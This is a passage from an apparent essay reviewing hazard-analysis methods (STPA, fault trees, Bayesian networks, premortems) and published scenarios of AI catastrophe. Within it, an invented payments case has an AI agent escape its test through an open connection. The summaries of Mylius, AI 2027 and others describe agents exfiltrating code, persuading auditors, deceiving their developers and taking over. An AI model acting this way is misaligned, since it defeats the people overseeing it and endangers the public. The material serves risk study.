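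4. *Write the loss scenarios.* These explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe command would have no effect.

For three of the commands in the payments case, the third step might produce this table.

| Control action | Not given | Given, but unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager approves the test | No hazard | Approves a machine with an open connection | Approves before anyone has checked the settings | Approval stays valid after the settings change |
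| Contractor shuts the agent down | Agent carries on in the office network | Agent stops halfway through rewriting live settings | Shutdown comes after the agent has logged in | Contractor restarts the agent with the connection still open |
| Regulator inspects the site | Nobody outside ever sees the machine | Inspector accepts the contractor's word | Inspection follows the test | One visit, with no return after changes |

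In the fourth step, the analyst examines what the controller believed, what feedback it had and which other goals it was pursuing. The causes of the manager's early approval include a mistaken belief about who checked the settings and the hurry after the rival's announcement. One cause of the missing inspection is the regulator's lack of power. The case is invented and its causes were known beforehand, so it shows only that STPA can account for them.

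### Managers, regulators and competitors

An analyst can force a structural cause into any of the five methods, but only some of them prompt for one.

| Method | Where the search starts | Managers and regulators | Competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault tree | The harm | As events, such as "nobody checked" | As an event below several gates |
| Event tree | A first event | As a branch, if their action is a safeguard | Mainly as the first event |
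| FMEA | Each part | If the analyst counts a task, such as approval, as a part | No obvious place |
| Bow-tie | An event in the middle | As barriers, or in the upkeep of barriers | As a condition that weakens barriers |
| STPA | Losses and the control structure | As controllers | As a pressure in the loss scenarios |

The sample control structure in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) has operations management at the top, above the human operators and automated controllers. Leveson (2003) had already applied the method to a public water system, including its organisational and social components. Public bodies have begun to appear in such diagrams for AI as well. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a block in the diagram can be an organisation, a process or an instrument. The researchers asked participants to concentrate on mapping the system, because a complete STPA was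 too complex for them. The researchers then used the maps to do a full analysis themselves.

A rival company gives the developer no orders, so it is not a controller even in STPA. The analysis can capture its influence at the fourth step, if the analyst asks why a manager was in a hurry. Whether the regulator is included depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Koessler and Schuett advise an organisation to include only parts it has some control over. A developer that followed this advice would limit its STPA to the company itself, leaving out both the regulator and the rival. A government that ran the same analysis could include the regulator, and would have a reason to ask what the regulator is unable to do.

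### A rushed launch in numbers

The choice of what to include also changes the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent acts outside its test with probability 0.05, that isolation fails with probability 0.1 and that monitoring misses the agent with probability 0.2. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them happen is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

or one test in a thousand. Now suppose that one launch in ten is rushed, and that in a rushed launch isolation fails half the time and monitoring misses the agent 80% of the time. To keep the overall averages at 0.1 and 0.2, the rates in the other launches have to be lower:

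isolation: (0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.9 ≈ 0.056

monitoring: (0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.9 ≈ 0.133

The chance that everything goes wrong is then

0.05 × (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.056 × 0.133) ≈ 0.0023

The risk is 2.3 times as high, even though the averages have not changed. Rushed launches are a tenth of all launches but account for about six-sevenths of the risk. If haste also made the agents less reliable, so that they left the test in 20% of rushed launches while the average across all launches stayed at 5%, the risk would rise to about 0.008.

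An analyst who misses the common cause will also misjudge the remedies. Suppose the developer considers adding a second monitor with the same miss rates as the first. Hurry affects both monitors, but their failures are otherwise independent.

| Measure | Risk if failures were independent | Risk with rushed launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| Second monitor | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |
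| No rushed launches | Not in the model | 0.0004 |

Adding the second monitor seems to remove 80% of the risk but removes only about 30%, because a team with no time sets up both monitors badly. Keeping to the normal schedule removes 84%, but the simpler model doesn't include that option. This supports the claim that leaving out organisational causes can hide remedies, although the size of the effect depends entirely on the invented figures.

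Multiplying the probabilities in an event tree gives the correct answer if the analyst enters the chance that monitoring misses the agent *once isolation has already failed*. Half of all isolation failures occur in rushed launches, so that chance is about 47%, and the mistake is entering the overall average of 20%. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect causes to the events whose probability they change. An analyst could draw one arrow from "rushed launch" to the isolation and another to the monitoring, but only after recognizing that rushing might affect them.

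In practice, safeguards sometimes share weaknesses. Leveson and Thomas describe lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose cells, according to the manufacturer, would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

### What the AI applications produced

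Koessler and Schuett's review is now mainly of historical interest. From more than 100 techniques, they chose ten for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most mental work. Their guide includes short illustrations, such as a researcher who comes to believe that a model is conscious and secretly gives it internet access. They left out methods for making people reliable at routine tasks because no routine task at these companies then seemed able to cause a catastrophe, but they advised reconsidering if that changed. In the payments case, the accident depends on a routine task, checking a network setting.

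*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure. The assessor looks for hazards near each "aspect" of an AI system, such as what it can do, what it knows about and what its surroundings allow it to do, then traces paths forward from the aspects to harms and backward from the harms. Because there are hardly any failure records, the assessor gives each path a broad band of likelihood and severity rather than an exact figure, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance of misuse given that it exists, and the chance of harm given misuse. Since each later figure depends on the one before, the assessor could account for a cause shared by several steps, but only if they notice it when setting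 the later figures.

Wisakanto and colleagues did not simply draw fault trees, partly because a neural network has no separate parts whose failure rates an engineer could combine. An AI system may also find a failure path that nobody has drawn, as the payments agent does when it discovers the open connection. A random fault would have to coincide with the opening, but an agent searching for a way out is likely to use any opening it can find. Touzet and colleagues make a related point about email fraudsters, who learn from their first hundred failures, so the next attempt is not another draw from the same distribution.

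The hazard search in this framework begins with the AI system, and society comes in mostly as the place where harm spreads. The same is true of much of *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which contains flowcharts for six catastrophes. In four of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control), the hazard is something AI can do, although gradual loss of control follows an economic path in which AI displaces workers until many people can no longer afford basic needs. Environmental harm begins instead with growing demand for AI and the data centres that serve it, and geopolitical harm begins with a race between states that raises tension until almost any event could start a war.

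Chin's flowcharts show that a pathway model can start with politics or economics. They provide less evidence that such models can reveal new risks, because Chin selected risks that people already discussed and drew one scenario for each, without probabilities. He concludes that model developers cannot control many of the risks, and recommends STPA for risks that involve feedback.

Touzet and colleagues catalogued methods, with an invented AI example for each, and included a comparison with five other industries. They found that people who build AI scenarios and people who estimate AI risks mostly work separately. In their sample fault tree, the top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing fakes, failed human oversight and recommendation algorithms that spread the material, but the tree does not show why the oversight was weak. Their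 sample Bayesian network likewise includes "insufficient testing" without giving a cause for it. These are teaching examples, and a full analysis could trace the causes further back.

Of the AI studies, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives the most weight to organisations. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the sketch, a company lets an AI agent it does not fully trust do research under several layers of monitoring, and the danger is that the agent sends the company's code outside. From a list of 18 hazards, Mylius pursued one and wrote loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

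In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent. The causes include a belief that closer monitoring will be enough and a lack of authority to overrule the research leaders. In other scenarios, the agent has persuaded an auditor to trust it, or a reset function has a software bug. The delayed shutdown is the kind of structural cause that critics say AI scenarios lack, and it came from asking when a shutdown might come too late.

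Mylius chose the four actions to show a range of causes, so the one scenario in four about competitive pressure does not measure how often STPA finds that cause. He compared his results with a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and nobody analysed the same system by another method. He also took the threat model as given and left out everything before deployment. He does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The trial he recommends would be a fairer test, in which one or two people at a company apply STPA to a real system and count the scenarios that the company's existing methods had missed.

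### Checks against later failures

The strongest claim for STPA comes from Leveson and Thomas, who teach the method. They say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more. They also report that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts' knowledge, and only STPA found its cause. This is the right kind of test, because the analysts could not work backward from the answer. But for details, their handbook refers readers to a collection of workshop presentations. It also doesn't report how many scenarios never led to anything, which matters because a method that generates longer lists will include the true cause more often.

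Leveson also judged STPA more complete than a fault tree in her own comparison. Koessler and Schuett say its advantage is still contested, and report the view that it may find *different* causes from older methods, not just more of them. If so, a company that replaced its fault trees with STPA would find new failure paths but miss some that it used to find.

Google has tried using the method to analyse the reliability of its ordinary services. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It is encouraging that the work took so little time. The claim about prevention is weaker evidence that the method can predict failures, because it concerns incidents that had already happened.

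None of the AI applications appears to have been checked even this much. Chin compares each pathway to a similar past event, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, but these comparisons cannot show whether the flowchart predicted anything. After an accident, investigators could check properly with CAST, a companion to STPA that uses the same kind of control diagram. If the developer had filed its diagram beforehand, they could see whether the unsafe action was in the table and whether the diagram included the organisation that contributed to it.

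### Diagrams that look complete

A tidy diagram may discourage people from looking for what is not in it. Touzet and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Leveson, warn that a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, can be convincing and still hide a whole area of failures that nobody examined. Its writers also tend to collect evidence that supports it. The same could happen with a fault tree, and psychologists have run experiments using fault trees with branches removed.

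A full STPA table covers only the controllers in the diagram. It can still give a particularly strong impression of completeness, because each command has a row of four cells and an analyst can tell when they are all filled. In the payments case, the contractor relied on its cloud supplier's default settings. If the supplier is missing from the control structure, nobody will ask how its choice of defaults could be unsafe, however carefully they fill in the other rows.

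Automation could make this worse. Mylius sees STPA's division into small tasks as an advantage, because language models could do more of the work. But a language model can also fill every cell of a table with plausible text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such an AI-assisted tool, treating the tool itself as a hazardous system. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The analysis led to 21 principles for what the tool writes and 8 for the surrounding system. Following them may catch bad entries, but probably not an organisation missing from the diagram the tool works from.

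Defenders of these methods can reply that an unwritten analysis has missing branches too, and that nobody can point to them. Mylius argues that a company without a systematic method cannot be highly certain that it has missed no significant risk. He is right that a method makes coverage easier to check, though having one doesn't provide that certainty either. A diagram gives outsiders something to correct. If someone showed the contractor's control structure to an employee of the cloud supplier, the employee could see at once that the supplier was not in it.

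Leveson would fix safety cases by having their writers try to show that the system is unsafe. Koessler and Schuett advise using several methods on the same problem, because each directs attention to different things. In the payments case, a fault tree leads to the engineer who could cause the outage without any AI, and STPA leads to the manager who approved the test too early, but both methods could miss the cloud supplier.

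## Experiments on how well people imagine failures

Psychologists can measure whether people notice that a diagram is incomplete. They have also tested ways of getting people to think of more causes, and studied how imagining an event affects judgements of its probability.

### The car that won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, while two other groups saw versions with three of the six named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting trouble belonged to each branch they saw.

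Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "other". In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". A group that saw none of the first three branches should therefore have put 46.8% in "other", but it put 14% there. Most of the missing branches' share went to the branches still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

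The psychologists repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated | Removed weight that reached "other" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
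| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing weight to "other" and the students moved only 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so chance may explain part of the difference. The later *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

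The "fully adjusted" figures come from other participants' answers, not repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was more accurate about cars.

This result strengthens the omission criticism when applied to AI. Suppose that organisational causes account for 40% of the risk of a payments outage, and an analyst's diagram leaves them out. If readers adjusted as the students and mechanics did on the first shortened tree, they would add only 6 to 16 percentage points to "other". The remaining 24 to 34 points would go to the technical causes in the diagram, making them look more important than they are. A manager using this diagram would overlook the rushed schedule and spend too much on the causes it showed.

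However, the participants only had to assign weights, not name the missing causes. A student who gave "other" 14% might well have thought of the ignition if asked for further causes.

### Why people overlook the missing branches

There are at least three possible explanations, which Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to separate in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something common if examples come to mind easily. Causes come to mind more easily when their branch is shown in the tree than when it is missing. The second is ambiguity about where a fault belongs, which may lead someone to count an ignition problem under "battery". The third is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

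Participants in the original study had some reason to trust the tree, because the instructions called the listed branches "major deficiencies", which suggests that whatever remained was minor. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately examined which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

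If availability is the main reason, a warning that the list may be incomplete will not help much. The original instructions already said that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, and the students still gave "other" far too little weight. Having reviewers write down their own causes before they see the diagram would probably help more, because the diagram couldn't influence what they think of.

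Slovic and colleagues also list six ways in which experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster.

- *Human error.* Poor training and a badly designed control room led operators at the Three Mile Island reactor to misdiagnose its problems repeatedly.
- *Too much faith in current science.* The pesticide DDT was in widespread use before scientists had even considered its side effects.
- *Neglect of the system as a whole.* The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.
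- *Slow, cumulative effects.* People had long counted accidents to miners as a cost of burning coal, but were slow to discover the effects of acid rain.
- *Responses to safety measures.* Dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, so floods become rarer but the average yearly loss grows.
- *Common causes.* At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the cables of several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

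Several of these involve organisations or whole systems, like the causes that critics find missing from AI scenarios. But the psychologists chose the examples after the harm was known and did not count the dangers that experts had foreseen, so the list can't show which kinds of cause experts miss most often.

### The premortem

A premortem is a meeting held before a project starts, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and explains why. Klein, who devised the method, describes how it works in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

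1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down reasons for the failure without consulting the others, including reasons that would normally be impolitic to mention.
4. The members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

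The method doesn't require a diagram or a list of components, so people can name causes outside the technology. At one large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded after the chief executive retired. Another blamed a change in a government agency's policies. In a different organisation, an executive pointed out that the team would not have time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned this in a 90-minute meeting about the project. People volunteered these structural causes because they were asked only why the project had failed. Harvard's Belfer Center has since applied the idea to AI.

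Klein presents these cases as successes, without a comparison group. The only research he cites is an experiment, *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which he says found that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

That is more than the experiment measured. In *The premortem*, Collins went back to it and found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly". Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could be the important ones or just rewordings of the first ten.

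Later experiments are more informative, though several measured confidence. Collins describes one from 2010 by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

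*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar result from an experiment with 53 students and a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between people working alone and people working in groups, although a sample that small could easily miss one.

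Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, as they often are. But it isn't evidence that they have become better at identifying risks, because someone can become more worried about a plan without having found its actual weakness.

### A test with a known answer

Gallop's experiment in *How to Catch a Black Swan* is the most useful for risk identification because its task came from a real project whose hidden risk was known. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Some teams learned the premortem and the others ordinary brainstorming. All had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

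A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as good only if it scored above 70 on both scales. The panel also checked whether each team had found the "black swan", a serious risk that the people on the historical project had missed.

According to Collins, the premortem teams identified significantly more good risks, proposed better changes to the plan and were more successful at finding the black swan. These measures come much closer to testing whether a method reveals failure paths that would otherwise go unnoticed. Because of the plausibility score, a team also could not win just by writing a longer list.

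The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so the sample is only about 17 to 25 teams, all working on the same torpedo. Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. The control group used brainstorming, so the experiment doesn't show how a premortem would compare with a fault tree or STPA.

A premortem can also distort which causes of failure people identify. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. The participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence but also led them to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than on their own skill or effort. People who did a premortem did no more than other participants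 to improve their results.

This complicates the use of premortems to find structural causes. In the payments case, a developer's staff might readily blame a rival's early launch or a supplier's poor defaults, which are both real causes, but say less about their own decision to approve the test. Their list would then include external causes but leave out the one the developer could change. However, the participants in these studies were judging their own performance, and a team discussing a shared project may be less forgiving of its members.

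### How detail affects probability

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. People often judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

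People can easily make the same error with AI scenarios. "The payments system goes offline for three days" covers every possible cause, including an engineer's mistake. "A rival's announcement leads to a rushed test, an AI agent escapes and the payments system goes offline for three days" covers only one. The second may well seem more likely because it explains how the outage happens. Adding the structural causes that critics ask for could therefore make a scenario more persuasive but less probable.

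Working through several scenarios can also inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most, perhaps because they could more easily imagine each scenario coming true.

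The fault-tree experiments found a milder version of this effect. People judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two, even though it covered the same causes. In a second study by the same psychologists, people who saw the full tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be more likely than people who saw a shortened tree did.

That last result could be an error or an improvement. If a reader had never thought of ignition faults, learning about them is a good reason to raise the estimate. Likewise, someone who hears for the first time that an AI agent might reach a payments system through a contractor's network should think an outage somewhat more likely. But it is a mistake to rate that one path as more probable than an outage from any cause, or to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In either case at least one estimate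 must be wrong, though we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

Slovic and colleagues give evidence that people give high estimates for vivid events even when nobody has written a scenario. In a study they report, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated yearly US deaths from 40 causes, after hearing that car accidents killed 50,000 people. Their estimates were similar for tornadoes (564 deaths) and asthma (506 deaths), although asthma killed around 20 times as many people. The estimates also correlated with newspaper coverage, which favoured dramatic deaths. The correlation remained strong when the researchers controlled for true death rates, though they note that public concern may influence newspapers as well as the reverse.

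They suspect that simply discussing an unlikely hazard makes it seem riskier. Their example is research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Some leading researchers publicly raised remote contamination risks and soon regretted it, as the debate grew heated and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. This is one episode and not an experiment, but anyone who publishes scenarios of AI catastrophe could face the same reaction.

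Expertise gives limited protection against overconfidence when experts have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it.

Separating writers from underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, doesn't by itself prevent these two mistakes, because readers can make them too. The students who trusted the shortened trees had not drawn them, and Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had only read one sentence. It might help if underwriters estimated the frequency of the general event, such as a long payments outage, before reading the story. They could then compare that figure with their estimate for the story, and would have to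 explain any story they rated likelier than the general event.

### Applying the results to AI

None of these experiments asked anyone to imagine a failure of an AI system. Cars were a convenient subject because their faults are familiar and the researchers knew which branches they had removed. Nobody has the full tree for a new AI system, so nobody can calculate how much weight "other" should have. Readers of an AI hazard list would probably underestimate the missing branches at least as badly as the students did, since it is even harder to recall a kind of failure nobody has experienced. The percentages cannot be assumed to apply to AI, because they come from small groups who divided up frequent, minor delays, whereas AI analysts have to judge rare catastrophes.

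Tetlock's results carry over with a similar qualification. His experts judged mutually exclusive outcomes, so probabilities that added up to more than 100% had to be wrong. The probabilities of ten AI catastrophes can add up to more than 100% without contradiction, because a cyberattack and a biological attack, for example, could happen in the same year. This would make inflated estimates harder to detect, but comparing the probability of a specific story with that of the general event it belongs to would still work as a test.

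Gallop's design could be adapted to compare engineers with language models. Counting the hazards on each list would repeat the mistake behind the 30% claim, because a model can easily produce fifty versions of one idea. A fairer trial would give both sides the plan for a system that later failed. Judges who did not know the source of each list would merge duplicates, discard implausible entries and count how many of the causes that investigators later found each list included. The failure would have to be more recent than the model's training data, since a model trained on the investigators' report could repeat the causes without having predicted them.

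## Written scenarios of AI catastrophe

Most published scenarios of AI catastrophe have not been through a trial like Gallop's, with blind judges and a known answer. Their writers work from what they know and expect. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) calls the approach possibilistic thinking, in which people who cannot calculate the odds of AI-based conflict imagine situations outside what they expect and concentrate on effects rather than probabilities. Brookings recommends the approach only with caution because it brings its own biases.

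Published scenarios differ most in what drives the harm, which may be an attacker, a race between companies and states, or an economy in which people slowly become unnecessary.

### A terrorist attack

Stephen Casper and colleagues' *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

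In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper sets the threshold for a major event at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same figures to define a critical incident. The threshold sets how large an attack must be, but someone will still have to decide how much a model must have contributed for the attack to count as AI-enabled, and whether a gang that does $1 billion of damage for ransom has committed terrorism.

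Casper expects the model to be either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model or an open-weight one. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and controls all access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

Casper names several steps companies can take to make closed models safer. Before training, a developer can remove dangerous research from the data. It can then train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them, monitor inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. Casper thinks these safeguards work well together, though not perfectly. But a model that helps with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful virology too, so no developer can have both the most useful model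 and the lowest risk. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave safeguards weak.

Open models have fewer reliable safeguards, and some users remove those and upload the modified models for others. Casper says there are 15,000 such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, though this count doesn't measure how many are capable enough to matter. He also says that open models stay about six months behind closed ones. If so, safeguards on the best closed model delay an attacker by about half a year, unless developers withhold the weights of dangerous models or distributors refuse to host them. Casper is less specific about governments in the interview, describing their task as making catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure.

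The Belfer Center's pre-mortem starts earlier than the AI example in *Dark Speculation*, with the choices that put a capable model within an attacker's reach. Examining those choices points to further remedies, such as limits on what distributors host. This only modestly supports the criticism about omissions, because people had argued for years about releasing open weights.

The prediction about models is hard to test. It would be wrong only if the attackers used a well-safeguarded closed model, and after an attack most people would call the safeguards poor because they had just failed. A fair test would need someone to rate each developer's safeguards beforehand. Casper also says an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, by around Christmas 2026. This forecast is easier to check because it has a date and can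 be tested without an attack.

Terrorism researchers give reasons to expect slower change. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A group that tries something new may waste scarce money and embarrass itself, while a vehicle or a gun is dependable. But the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?* notes that new technology has changed terrorism before. Airliners gave terrorists a spectacular target in the 1960s, at about the time television reached people's homes.

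The 80% figure is a share of attacks, most of which fall far below the pre-mortem's threshold. It is therefore weak evidence about the worst attack of the next decade, though it is good evidence about what the next terrorist will do. Using it to judge the worst case would repeat the Lucretius problem.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It describes in dated episodes how AI might develop from 2025 onward. The team aimed to predict events rather than recommend a policy. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of AI research, AI goals and security. Others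 have since played games based on the story.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each AI model to help build the next. China has too few advanced chips because of US export controls, so it pools its computing power in one national project and steals the weights of an OpenBrain model. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest model is deceiving them, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

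The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee carries on, mainly because China is only months behind. The AI systems gain influence over both governments and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and OpenBrain returns to models that people can monitor. The government transfers computing power from the other American companies to OpenBrain so that the country keeps its lead, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

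*AI 2027* describes the political and commercial pressures around the model as well as its deception and takeover. The race with China explains why people keep a model they have reason to distrust, and rivalry between American companies adds to the hurry. The government is at first a customer and a protector of secrets, and later shares in the vote on which the catastrophe depends. Because that vote could have gone the other way, the story is a counterfactual narrative, as Carpenter and colleagues define the term.

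Because the episodes have dates, they can be checked against events. In early 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for the 2025 predictions. They estimated that progress on the measurable items had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. If that pace continued, the committee's vote would come about 46 months after publication instead of 30, in early 2029. A constant pace is doubtful, though, because the plot depends on research speeding up. The forecasters lengthened their own timelines during 2025, then shortened them in an April 2026 update.

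One political prediction came true more than a year early. In the story, the US Defense Department signs large contracts with AI companies in late 2026. The AI Futures Project points out that the department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025.

But the scenario's ending depends on the judgement that officials who fear a rival would keep using an AI system after seeing evidence that it deceives them. Such behaviour is harder to predict than a contract. Accurate predictions of contracts and test scores add little support to that judgement. They are also weak evidence for the likelihood of the whole sequence, which is lower than that of any single step.

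### Harm that builds up slowly

Other writers have focused on the gradual change that Carpenter and colleagues left out of their model. In an early example, the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning improves people's ability to reach goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, more than their ability to get what they really want, such as safety. Companies and governments would keep improving the numbers while losing the ability to notice that the world was getting worse. In the second half of the essay, some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and a shock sets off a chain of failures that people cannot reverse.

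*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a fuller account of how people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function.

1. Companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Those that hold back lose ground to competitors.
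2. Institutions then need people less, and have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for instance, depends less on its citizens' work and cooperation.
3. People's formal powers weaken too. Consumers with less income have less say over what companies produce, and voters rely on AI systems to understand increasingly complicated policies.
4. Each change helps the others along. Companies use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, and media made by AI accustom people to it.
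5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if almost everyone wants to.

The scenario depends on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour with countries that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep their votes and benefits after they stop working. Strong institutions can evidently protect people whose labour a state doesn't need. Nobody knows whether they could still do so if most of the population were in that position and the people who run the institutions had also handed their work to AI.

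In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh provides terms for comparing scenarios of gradual and sudden catastrophe. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which interact and weaken a society's ability to recover until a further event causes the society to collapse.

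Suppose, for example, that a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and smaller harms reduce that capacity by 1 each year. A shock of size 6 does no lasting damage in the first year, when the capacity is 9, but causes collapse in the fifth year, when the capacity has fallen to 5. An analyst who studied only the final shock would call the catastrophe sudden and try to prevent that one event. If the analyst scored each smaller harm separately, none would look catastrophic.

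An accumulative path can end abruptly, but it counts as accumulative because the final event would have been survivable without the earlier damage. Gradual disempowerment also fits the category, though it needs no final shock. Kilian (2024) traces similar interactions, in which AI development weakens trust, shifts power and erodes people's ability to make decisions. He proposes studying them through scenario mapping and simulation.

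### How common is the omission?

Politics and economics drive both *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, two of the best-known AI scenarios, though most scenarios may leave these factors out.

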